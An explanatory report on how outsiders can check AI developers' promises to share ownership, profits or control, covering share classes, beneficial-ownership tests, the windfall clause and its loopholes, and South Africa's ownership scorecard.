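# Verifying Ownership and Benefit-Sharing Commitments Made by AI Developers

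## What AI developers have promised to share, and what a check must establish

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to share some of the resulting wealth or power with people other than their ordinary investors. A charity is a large shareholder in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave a trust the power to choose most of its board, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, has said he will give shares directly to the public. An outside check of such a promise must establish whether anything binds the company to it, who gets the money and the votes, and whether anyone has received anything yet.

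Researchers classify these promises as "AI benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines the international version as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits across borders. It distinguishes three routes: sharing the ingredients of AI, such as computing power and data; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the financial proceeds. Promises of profits and company shares fall under the third route and are harder to check than the others. A hospital that receives a free account can see whether it works, but ownership is recorded mostly in documents that few people read, some of which outsiders never see.

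In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which "superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity". He thought that firms could adopt it voluntarily at first, for instance through a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away profits above a very high threshold. The first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "broadly distributed benefits", is similar. Bostrom thought a guarantee of shared benefits was valuable only so far as people could trust the commitments behind it. He knew that his wording was vague and expected that someone would have to turn it into "a set of specific verifiable requirements", work that is still unfinished.

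### What a share is, and how it comes apart

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. *Stocks*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, gives three reasons to buy shares: the price may rise, the company may pay out part of its earnings as dividends, and the holder can vote and so influence the company. Economic rights are the rights to dividends, the proceeds of a sale, and a portion of what is left when the company winds up. Control rights are the rights to vote, to appoint and remove directors (the members of the board that oversees the company), to veto decisions, or to direct how shares are used.

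An ordinary share carries both a financial stake and votes, roughly in proportion, and there are good reasons to keep them together. Hu and Black (2006) explain in *The New Vote Buying* that people who stand to gain or lose money have an incentive to vote well. The link also lets investors gain control of a company by buying its shares, and managers have part of their authority because the economic owners elect the directors.

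A company can nonetheless separate voting rights from rights to profits by creating several classes of shares in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, has done this. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held about 14.6% of the stock after the listing. Amazon's Class N shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that share 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no economic rights.

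Splits between economic and voting rights are legal and increasingly common, so they are not a sign of bad faith. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. But a split makes a bare percentage nearly meaningless, because "5% of the company" could mean economic rights, voting rights or both.

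The names of share classes do not help much either. Class N shares carry a financial stake without votes at Anthropic, and roughly the reverse at OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, attribute the OpenAI Foundation's control of the board to a special Class N share in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The foundation's 26% economic stake is separate common stock, so on their reading the foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board.

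Private contracts can also separate money from votes, and these are harder to spot. Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares and signs a contract with a bank that offsets any gain or loss on them. The investor no longer has a financial stake in the share price but keeps the 1,000 votes. Hu and Black call this "empty voting" in a companion paper, *Empty voting and hidden morphable ownership*. An investor who signs a larger contract profits when the company does badly, and so has a reason to vote for bad decisions. Other investors take on the economic exposure without the votes, but often have a practical ability to get the votes when they matter. Hu and Black's examples come from hedge funds in the 2000s, but a charity could also appear on a company's share register with full rights after signing most of them away in a side agreement that the register doesn't show.

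### Who the owner really is

The beneficial owner of an asset is the person who benefits from it or controls it, whoever is named as its holder. If Ana buys shares, puts them in her cousin's name, collects the dividends from him and tells him how to vote, the cousin is the holder and Ana is the beneficial owner. This kind of arrangement is often innocent, and stockbrokers routinely hold shares for their customers in the same way. It becomes a problem when the public believes that the cousin is the owner.

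An arrangement is nominal if the named holder lacks most of the economic rights, the control rights or both. Ownership is substantive if the holder can receive the value and use the powers that the stake is said to carry. A stake that a company has openly described as non-voting can therefore still be substantive.

Promises made to "the public" or "humanity" raise a problem that Ana and her cousin do not have. Ana would notice if her dividends stopped, but a missed payment to humanity may go unnoticed because no particular person was due to receive it. The holder of the shares may also be closely tied to the company that gave them. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for example, 5% of the company's shares go to a fund that the company wholly owns.

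### Five types of promise

The promises that AI developers and their founders have made, or have floated, fall into five types.

- A share of profits. Google, now among the largest AI developers, announced in 2005 that it would commit 1% of its profits and equity to philanthropy, a pledge recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*.
- A shareholding for a charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds the stake of roughly 26% in OpenAI that Aguilar and Bracy describe.
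- A trust with power over the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect or remove a majority of the company's directors but does not run its daily business, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).
- A personal giving pledge. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of his or her equity in the company, as Lichtenberg reports.
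- A stake for a government or the public. OpenAI explored granting the US government 5% of the company before its planned listing, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

Some arrangements do not fit a single type. The OpenAI Foundation both holds shares and has power over the board. Anthropic's fund resembles a charity's shareholding, except that the fund is not a charity and the company has not given it up. Who made the promise also matters, because a founder's pledge concerns the founder's own shares, and the company owes nothing if the founder changes his mind.

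The list leaves out one common assurance, that a developer is a public benefit corporation (PBC), because that status transfers no money, shares or votes to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Korea Times that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

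### The four questions

A check on any of these promises has to answer four questions.

1. Is there a binding instrument? An instrument is a legal document that creates an obligation or right, such as a charter clause, a contract or a trust deed. A blog post is normally not one, and a clause that leaves the decision to the board's discretion binds the board to very little.
2. Who gets the money? This covers dividends, the right to sell, and what happens to the stake when the company issues new shares to others and so shrinks everybody's percentage, an effect known as dilution.
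3. Who has control? Besides votes, this takes in who appoints the people who cast them and who can change the rules later.
4. What has been delivered? Shares that have reached the holder count here, and so does cash that has reached the people it was meant for. They are different achievements.

A legally binding commitment can still give its recipient little. In an invented example, a company worth $20 billion announces that a children's charity will own 10% of it, and newspapers report a gift of $2 billion. The company amends its charter to create a special class of shares and issues them to the charity. The commitment is now binding, but the shares carry no vote and no right to dividends, and the charity cannot sell them without the board's consent, which the board refuses to give.

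The next year, the company pays $300 million in dividends. An ordinary holder of 10% would have received $30 million, but the charity receives nothing. The company then issues new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, which reduces the charity's stake from 10% to 8%. The charity has no vote, so it cannot vote against this. After five years, the share price has doubled and the charity's accounts show a valuable asset, but no child has benefited. The announcement was accurate, and the charity does own the shares, but the arrangement is nominal.

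Suppose instead that the charity could sell its shares at any time and that they became ordinary shares in the buyer's hands, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do when sold to an unaffiliated party. The charity would still have no vote and no dividends, but it could sell at close to the market price and so realize most of the stake's economic value. A summary of a stake is therefore a poor substitute for its terms, because it may leave out the clause that determines what the stake is worth.

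A company can also share benefits without being obliged to. If it signs nothing but sends the same charity $50 million every December, it has delivered far more than the company with the special shares, yet it can stop next year without breaking any obligation.

The gap between holding assets and delivering benefits also exists in practice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. The foundation's grants that year came to about $41 million, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. That comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI completed the restructuring behind the stake only in October 2025, and the foundation has since announced a $1 billion commitment. Still, a reader who wants to know what the public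 has received needs the grant total rather than the value of the holdings.

### Why the question became pressing

For most of the past decade these promises concerned private companies with little profit to share. Three developments in 2025 and 2026 changed that.

In 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company alongside a stand-alone nonprofit. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, ranks the nonprofit as the country's largest charity. The charity's value depends largely on the terms of its stake in one company.

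Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering in November 2026, the largest stock market debut on record, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects his company to be ready to go public in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). A listing gives pledged shares a daily price and a ready market, which removes one legitimate reason for not delivering on a pledge. It also brings in new shareholders, who may object to money going to others, and requires the company to publish terms that it could previously keep private.

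The third push was public worry about jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026, cited by the Los Angeles Times, 71% of US adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. When Anthropic announced its fund that October, it said the fund might be used to address disruption to workers. Musk replied that he would give shares directly to the public, and a day later promised SpaceX stock to "every kid in America", without giving details.

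Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's announcement was closer to a statement of intent than to "an act now". Anthropic had said that details of the fund's governance would follow. Mittendorf's description fits most such announcements on the day they appear, so the next step is to ask what kind of evidence could later show that the developer had acted on its intention.

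### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on the four questions, and they differ a good deal in what they can settle.

- Contract theory can show which promises a self-interested firm would have reason to keep and where the loopholes lie. It contains no facts about what any particular company has done.
- Legal and accounting tests supply criteria for deciding who owns or controls something. Applying them properly takes the full documents, which outsiders seldom have.
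- Court and regulator cases expose ownership on paper only in great detail, because judges and regulators can compel disclosure. They cover the schemes that someone caught, so they say little about how common such schemes are.
- Field experiments and register data can measure how often owners stay hidden and how often auditors miss things. The subjects are mostly ordinary companies, and the step from them to AI developers is an inference.
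- A supervised agreement, such as the one between OpenAI and two state attorneys general, establishes duties that a public official can enforce. Its existence does not prove compliance.
- Outside reviews and sworn testimony reach the company's conduct after the promise. Reviewers depend on the access they get, and witnesses often have a side in the quarrel.
- Securities filings describe the terms of a stake more fully than any other public source, and companies face liability for misstatements in them. The SEC does not vouch for their accuracy, as the cover of Anthropic's own registration statement makes plain, and a filing can leave later decisions to the board.
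- Bare announcements fix the date and wording of a promise, which is useful when someone later wants to compare it with events. On their own they cannot establish that the promise binds anybody.

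## Theory: how a promise to share profits can be written, checked and evaded

Checking a promise to share profits starts with its wording. The most carefully worked-out wording is in a proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which develops Bostrom's idea of a windfall clause into the outline of a contract. Two difficulties recur in later writing about the clause. A company has many ways to make its profits look smaller, and someone has to be able to take it to court.

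### The trigger, the rates and the recipient

Inflation and growth alone could carry a company over a fixed dollar threshold, so O'Keefe and colleagues instead compare its yearly profit, before income tax, with gross world product, the total output of the world economy in that year. They count a profit of at least 1% of world output as a windfall. The rates rise in bands, as in an income tax. The dollar column below assumes a world output of $120 trillion, roughly its present size.

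| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

With *P* for the company's profit and *G* for gross world product, the yearly payment is

$$\text{Payment} = 0.01\,\max(0,\,P-0.001G) + 0.19\,\max(0,\,P-0.01G) + 0.30\,\max(0,\,P-0.1G)$$

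Each term adds the increase in the rate at one threshold. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $0.8 billion. A company with ten times that profit, $2 trillion, would owe $10.8 billion on the second band and 20% of the remaining $800 billion. The total of $170.8 billion is about 8.5% of its profit and more than two hundred times the smaller company's payment.

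O'Keefe and colleagues offer these bands as an illustration and doubt that they are the best ones. On 2018 figures, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second band, and they found no company that had ever reached the third. The largest technology companies earn more today, but OpenAI and Anthropic are far from earning $120 billion in profit. The 1% band is partly meant to give a company practice with small payments before it owes large ones. It would also give outsiders an early chance to see whether the arrangement works.

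Both inputs are fairly easy to check, since profit comes from the company's financial statements and world output from a body such as the World Bank. The company's contract is with a "distributor", the organisation that would receive and spend the money, so the distributor is the one that can sue. But the distributor could also misuse the money, and in the United States usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for that. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea of using the charity's charter to give a third party the right to monitor and sue the managers.

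### Why a board could sign

Directors have to act in the company's interests, which is hard to reconcile with giving away $170.8 billion. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows corporate donations if they are reasonable. Its courts use the tax limit on deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. On the schedule above, payments pass 10% of profit once profit reaches about 1.9% of world output, so a very large windfall would exceed the courts' guide.

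O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year (in 2010 dollars). After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 1% chance, they put the cost at signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a company with a real chance of such profits.

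A shareholder who objected would also have to sue within about three years of signing, according to O'Keefe and colleagues' reading of Delaware law. They treat later payments under a valid contract as debts the company owes, which do not restart the three-year period. The signing date is therefore one of the first things to look for. A clause signed when the windfall already looks likely costs the company more and is easier to challenge.

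### Ways to owe less

When the share owed rises with profit, a company can owe less by splitting its profit between companies or years. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earns $2.4 trillion in one year owes $250.8 billion. Two companies earning $1.2 trillion each owe $21.6 billion between them. A single company that spreads the $2.4 trillion evenly over two years also owes $21.6 billion in total.

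A company that signs a profit-sharing promise could evade it by booking profit in a subsidiary, parent or sister company that never signed. Multinationals already shift profits to reduce their taxes. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (2026) covers 77 oil, gas and mining groups, which declared 76% of their profits in the countries where they extract and more than half of the rest in tax havens. According to the Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026), havens receive about 12 cents of a typical dollar of profit but about 20 cents of each additional dollar in a commodity boom. These are not AI companies, but a windfall clause would give AI developers a similar incentive to shift profits.

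Researchers could detect profit shifting because they had country-by-country reports, in which large groups list their profits by location. For a windfall clause, the consolidated income statement is a better record because it combines the results of a parent and its subsidiaries, wherever they book their profits. A clause that binds the parent and uses the consolidated figure prevents most evasion through profit shifting within the group. Verifiers need to check who signed, because if only an operating subsidiary did, the clause may not cover profits in its parent or sister companies.

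**Charges from the owners** are harder to catch, because they lower consolidated profit as well. Will Greenman, in an online exchange about enforcing the clause, raised the case of a company that buys assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. The shareholders receive the excess through the purchase price, and the company reports less profit as it writes the assets down. Fees or rents paid to a founder's other businesses would have the same effect, and courts have seen this pattern in disputes over net-profit contracts. A verifier can look for such charges in the accounts, in the note on related-party transactions, and can check whether the clause requires market prices and an independent valuation.

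Paying dividends early doesn't reduce a company's profit, but it can leave the company without the cash to pay the share it promised. O'Keefe and colleagues think Delaware law prevents this if the promise is binding, because dividends must come out of a surplus that takes account of the company's debts. English law allows dividends only out of profits, and *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a lawyer's analysis from a project shelved in 2023, treats that rule as enough protection. That protection looks weak, since a company with large past profits could satisfy the rule and still leave the distributor unpaid. A ban on dividends until the company has made the year's payment would be stronger, and a listed company's dividend announcements would reveal a breach.

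A company might try to evade a profit-sharing clause by selling its valuable technology to a company the clause does not bind. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that this would not pay. The clause takes its share of the sale price, which counts as profit, so shareholders lose unless the buyer pays at least what the business was worth. Greenman found a gap in this argument. Suppose a well-informed shareholder thinks one business unit has a 30% chance of producing a windfall soon, and few others believe it. The company sells the unit to an unbound company in return for shares in that company, then passes those shares to its own shareholders. They still have a stake in the unit, so a low price costs them little.

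If the seller's total profit that year, including a $50 billion gain on the sale, stays under $120 billion, it owes nothing. If the unit later earns $2 trillion a year, the distributor misses out on $170.8 billion each year. The distributor could sue, but it might have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale, and a court may be reluctant to find that one unit was about to be worth more than 1% of GDP. The English analysis recommends requiring the company to notify the distributor, even if only a day ahead, before it transfers intellectual property to a third party in exchange for shares, so that the distributor can ask a court to block the transfer. A term requiring any buyer to take on the clause would give stronger protection.

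**Change of domicile.** Moving the company's legal home changes the rules on its dividends and share issues. The contract can name a governing law that stays the same wherever the company moves, and can forbid a move without the distributor's consent. Company registers record any move.

A company can stay in a lower band by recognising revenue later or costs earlier. Averaging profit over several years would remove most of the gain from this, and a growing balance of deferred revenue would be a warning sign. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered tying the payment to stock-market value, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders, but a company might then owe money in a year without profits.

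Drafters can also create loopholes. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier conference paper, suggested that a clause could relieve a company whose combined tax and clause payments passed some reasonable threshold. The company would then have a second figure to manipulate, which an outsider would also have to audit.

### What a court would enforce

English contracts need consideration, meaning that each side gives something of value, so a company's promise to fund a charity that will distribute its profits is usually not enforceable if the charity gives nothing in return. The distributor can fix this by making a small payment or helping with the company's other grants, or the parties can sign a deed, a formal document that needs no consideration. American law makes promises to charities easier to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a rule that makes a promise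 binding if the company should expect others to act on it, and they argue that setting up a distributor would satisfy even the stricter courts of California and New York.

A bigger problem is that English courts rarely imply a duty to perform a contract in good faith, and tend to read even an express one narrowly. American contract law does imply this duty, which would make some of the evasions above a breach. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends opening the contract with its purpose, adding general and specific duties of good faith, and banning particular manoeuvres in case a judge disregards the rest. The lawyer still advised companies outside England not to choose English law, mainly because the remedies for breach looked weak.

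Greenman asked what damages a company would owe if a court valued the contract as it stood on the day of signing. In the example from O'Keefe and colleagues, that value is around $1 billion at most, while the payment due is $488 billion a year, so the company would do best to break the contract and pay the damages. The clause was lawful to sign because the windfall was improbable, and the same improbability would keep the damages low. Greenman later accepted that an established rule on damages gives the right result in the plain case, where a company books the windfall and refuses to pay. The early sale of a business unit remains the hard case. A contract can reduce the problem by fixing in advance the sum due for a breach.

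If many developers adopted the clause and publicly urged others to follow, the regulator might treat this as coordination between competitors under English competition law, and the contracts would then be void. The lawyer thought this unlikely but still advised signatories not to publicise their adoption of the clause loudly, which would make their promises harder to verify.

### Who could sue so rich a company

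Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote the best-known criticism of the clause in 2020, and O'Keefe later published it with his permission as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion of annual profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers in a single year to escape the clause. The drafters have to write it before the money exists, on a budget that might reach $10 million if they are lucky, a millionth of what the company could spend.

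Leike looked for precedents and found nothing close. He put the imbalance at under a thousand to one in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners with almost no money. He admitted that his figures were invented, and they fit Bostrom's original version, in which everything above about $1 trillion a year goes to humanity. On the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, a company with $11 trillion of profit would owe just under $2 trillion, so the imbalance falls to about 200,000 to one, which is still far larger than any a court has dealt with.

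A reader of the critique objected that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once the best lawyers have made the best arguments, the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence. This seems right about trials but less so about loopholes, because a company can pay people to search for years and needs to find only one.

O'Keefe replied that much depends on who would sue the company. Millions of individual beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit, whereas one distributor, or a handful, would have a lot to gain from suing. He wanted the company to pay the distributor's legal costs. He and his colleagues had already suggested this, along with giving the distributor access to any AI that gave the company an advantage in court. He also pointed to covenants, the side promises that lenders routinely obtain from borrowers, such as keeping proper accounts and not moving the company's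 legal home. Covenants help with verification as well as enforcement, because a company can break a reporting covenant years before any windfall, which gives the distributor an early warning and a reason to act.

His preferred solution was to turn the obligation into a security, a standard claim that investors can buy and sell. Investors who owned the claim would have their own money at stake, so they would read the accounts and pay for lawyers, and a falling price might suggest that they had spotted an evasion. But a distributor that sold the claim early would receive only what investors would pay for a remote chance of a windfall, and any windfall would go to them. The distributor would need to keep a large part of the claim for the public to benefit.

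### Whether the accounts would show it

So large an obligation probably wouldn't appear in the company's annual report. Under IAS 37, the international accounting standard on uncertain liabilities, a company does not have to disclose a possible payment if the chance of making it is remote, and American rules are similar. That remote chance is also largely why directors can lawfully sign the clause, so the condition that protects them keeps the promise out of the accounts. The company would normally disclose the promise only once it thought a payment had become a real possibility, which may be too late for anyone to negotiate better terms.

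The lack of any mention in the accounts therefore proves little either way. A clause can deal with this by requiring the company to publish the contract and certify each year how its profit compares with the threshold, even when it owes nothing.

### Whether competitors would sign, and believe one another

A company that is alone in signing a promise to share its profits may handicap itself, because investors may prefer a rival that keeps all its profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled when all the competitors would want to sign. In their model, companies race to build AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly. Chance determines each company's capability, and the company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score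 wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. Every company would prefer a safe race, but each can improve its chances of winning by being a little less careful than the others. For two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, which they can see once the race begins, the model's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58.

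Under the windfall clause, the winner gives a pledged share of its prize to good causes, which the companies may dislike to some degree, measured on the same scale as enmity. The clause makes the race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If the winner pledges everything, no company gains by cutting corners, the risk falls to zero, and each company gets 1 minus its dislike of the causes. Both companies are therefore better off signing if their dislike is below 0.42. With five companies, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they disliked the causes more than a rival's victory.

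The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company loses by going first. Bova and colleagues also checked whether companies would want to back out once they knew who was ahead. Usually they would not, because a leader with a close rival still benefits from a calmer race. But a leader so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway would want to back out, because it gives up money and gets nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected companies to lose interest as a windfall came nearer, but they considered only money and reputation, while Bova and colleagues also considered the danger of the race. Delaware law favours signing early whichever group is right.

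The model by Bova and colleagues assumes that the winner always pays what it pledged. They discuss the fear that it might refuse, but expect companies to find credible ways to commit because they all gain from doing so. Payoffs change in proportion to the pledged share, so if everyone thinks the chance of payment is 50%, a full pledge has the same effect as a pledge of half the prize that is sure to be paid. In the two-company race, with a dislike of 0.3, the results are as follows.

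| Chance that the winner pays | Risk of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 |
| 0% | 23% | 0.58 |

At even odds the companies would still sign, since 0.62 is better than 0.58, but they would lose more than half of the safety benefit. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatories trust one another. The winner also has a strong incentive to refuse to pay, because the race is over by the time the payment is due and donating would not make it any safer. A court or some other outside force has to make it pay.

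The model assumes nearly everything an outside check would have to establish. It assumes that companies know whether all their rivals have signed, that everyone can see who won and how much the prize is worth, and that the winner can't hide any of this by the methods described above. Requiring everyone to sign also makes the clause look more like an agreement between competitors than a contract between one company and one charity, which brings back the worry about competition law.

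As of late 2026, no AI developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause, which would commit it to pay out a rising share of profits above a threshold tied to world output. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, last edited in May 2025, still lists the clause as a proposal, and none of the main promises by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google includes one. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns was probably the closest equivalent. A company could have signed a clause privately without having to disclose it in its annual report.

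## Legal and accounting tests of real ownership

OpenAI, Anthropic and their founders have promised shares and votes instead of a windfall clause, so an outsider has to check whether the named holder of a stake really owns it. Governments and accountants already have to answer that question when they trace laundered money, watch for takeovers, draw up group accounts and measure black ownership in South Africa. Their rules supply four tests, which serve different purposes and can produce different results for the same shares.

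### Finding the person behind the holder

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants banks and governments to identify the human being behind a company or trust. Its glossary defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who "ultimately owns or controls" a customer, or for whom someone carries out a transaction. The definition also covers any natural person with "ultimate effective control" over a company or trust, so a company cannot itself be a beneficial owner.

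Many countries apply a percentage threshold to company ownership, commonly 25%, so a 10% shareholder may not appear. The Tax Justice Network (2022), a campaign group, observed in *No, the proposals are not enough* that the FATF definition has no such threshold for trusts. It covers the settlor who put in the assets, the trustees, the beneficiaries and anyone with power to supervise the trustees. The group also wanted governments to identify people who benefit indirectly, such as those whose tuition fees a trust pays or who use its yacht. A trust for the benefit of humanity has no list of beneficiaries to check, so in practice the FATF test would identify its trustees and whoever directs them.

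American securities law has a narrower test, used to reveal who is building up influence over a listed company. Under Rule 13d-3 (eCFR, *Determination of beneficial owner*), a beneficial owner is anyone who "directly or indirectly, through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise" has or shares voting power or investment power. Voting power includes the power to tell someone else how to vote, and investment power is the power to sell the shares or direct their sale.

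That definition does not include the right to dividends. Ana would be a beneficial owner under the rule because she told her cousin how to vote the shares in his name, but not if she had only collected the dividends.

The rule has several provisions against evasion. A person who can acquire shares within sixty days, such as by using an option or revoking a trust, counts as their beneficial owner. If the person acquired that right in order to influence control of the company, they count as the beneficial owner as soon as they acquire it. Anyone who uses a trust or proxy as part of a scheme to avoid reporting also counts. The SEC (2023) has explained how a contract that settles only in cash, such as the hedges Hu and Black worried about, may make an investor a beneficial owner.

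Listed companies use the same rule for the table of major holders in their filings. The instruction for the table, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, requires companies to separate sole from shared voting power, and sole from shared investment power. The percentages in the table can be based on different share totals. If a company has 900 shares and an investor holds only an option on 100 new ones, exercisable next month, the investor appears at 10%, or 100 out of 1,000, while everyone else's percentage is still out of 900.

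### Control in the accounts

Accountants test for control to decide which companies and trusts belong in a group's accounts. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) (IFRS 10), an investor controls an entity only if it has power over the entity, has "exposure, or rights, to variable returns", and can use its power to affect those returns. American companies mostly follow a separate US standard, which has a comparable test for trusts and other entities not governed by votes.

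Power means existing rights that give the investor "the current ability to direct" the activities that matter most to the entity's returns. Whether an investor has power depends on more than its percentage of the votes. In the standard's worked examples, a shareholder with 48% of the votes has power if thousands of people hold the rest and none has more than 1%. A shareholder with 45% does not have power if two others hold 26% each, because those two can together outvote it.

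Only substantive rights count, meaning rights that the holder has the practical ability to use. A right may fail this test because of a financial penalty, a price that makes it too expensive to exercise, a very short period in which to use it, a missing procedure or a lack of information. In the earlier invented example, the charity could sell its shares only if the board agreed, so it would have trouble showing that its right to sell was substantive.

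Variable returns include dividends, fees, tax benefits and even fixed interest on a loan, since the borrower may fail to pay. A company that lends money to a trust is therefore financially exposed to the trust, even if the company is not a beneficiary.

The third condition, the link between power and returns, distinguishes people who decide for themselves from people who decide on someone else's behalf. If a single party can dismiss a decision maker without giving a reason, the decision maker is an agent, and accountants treat the agent's powers as belonging to that party. Trustees whom a company can remove at will are therefore the company's agents, even if the trust deed makes them look independent.

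IFRS 10 also lists informal signs of power for cases in which an investor's rights are unclear. The investor may be able to choose the entity's managers without a contractual right to do so, it may dominate nominations for the board, or its related parties may make up most of the board. Accountants give less weight to signs of a special relationship, such as managers who used to work for the investor or an entity that depends on it for funding, staff or technology.

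### Scoring votes and money separately

South Africa's Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment policy scores companies partly on how much of them black people own. The score counts when a company deals with state bodies, which gives companies a reason to overstate black ownership. The South African Government said that many deals had high levels of legal black ownership but delivered much smaller economic benefits to the shareholders, and it created the ownership scorecard in response.

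The scorecard is in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Amended Code Series 000* (2013), whose first principle is that "substance takes precedence over legal form". Ownership carries 25 points:

| What the score measures | Points | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the hands of black people | 4 | 25% plus one vote |
| Votes in the hands of black women | 2 | 10% |
| Economic interest of black people | 4 | 25% |
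| Economic interest of black women | 2 | 10% |
| Economic interest of disadvantaged groups, employee and community schemes, and co-operatives | 3 | 3% |
| Economic interest of new entrants | 2 | 2% |
| Net value | 8 | 25%, in stages |

Net value is what remains of the stake after the debts that the holders took on to buy it. A definition in the Government Gazette (2019) covers debts of companies and trusts in the chain of ownership as well as the participants' own, so nobody can hide a loan by placing it one level up. With *E* for the value of the stake, *D* for the purchase debt and *F* for the value of the whole company, the net share is

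$$N = \frac{E-D}{F}$$

The score is the lower of two results, up to a maximum of 8:

$$8\times\frac{N}{25\%\times g}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8\times\frac{\text{economic interest}}{25\%}$$

The factor *g* rises from 10% in the first year to 20% in the second, 40% in years three and four, 60% in years five and six, 80% in years seven and eight, and 100% in the ninth. A company can therefore sell shares on credit and still earn points, but the portion that the holders own free of debt has to grow roughly on this schedule. If the company earns less than 40% of the 8 points for net value, its overall rating drops one level.

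Ownership through other companies counts in proportion, so someone who owns 40% of a holding company that owns 25% of a developer owns 10% of the developer. The codes relax this rule for votes and economic interest. At one point in the chain, a holding company that is at least 51% black-owned may count as wholly black-owned, so a 51% stake in a company that holds 25% of a developer can score as 25% instead of 12.75%. This concession does not apply to net value, which is one reason to trust the net value score more than the others.

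A trust's deed must define the beneficiaries, or a class of them, and fix their shares by percentage or formula, leaving the trustees no discretion over those terms. When the trust ends, everything it has accumulated goes to the beneficiaries or a body that represents them. To earn full points, the company also needs a competent person's certificate that the trust has a legitimate and fully disclosed commercial purpose. A company gets no credit for claims it cannot document, which is a sensible default for readers of corporate announcements too.

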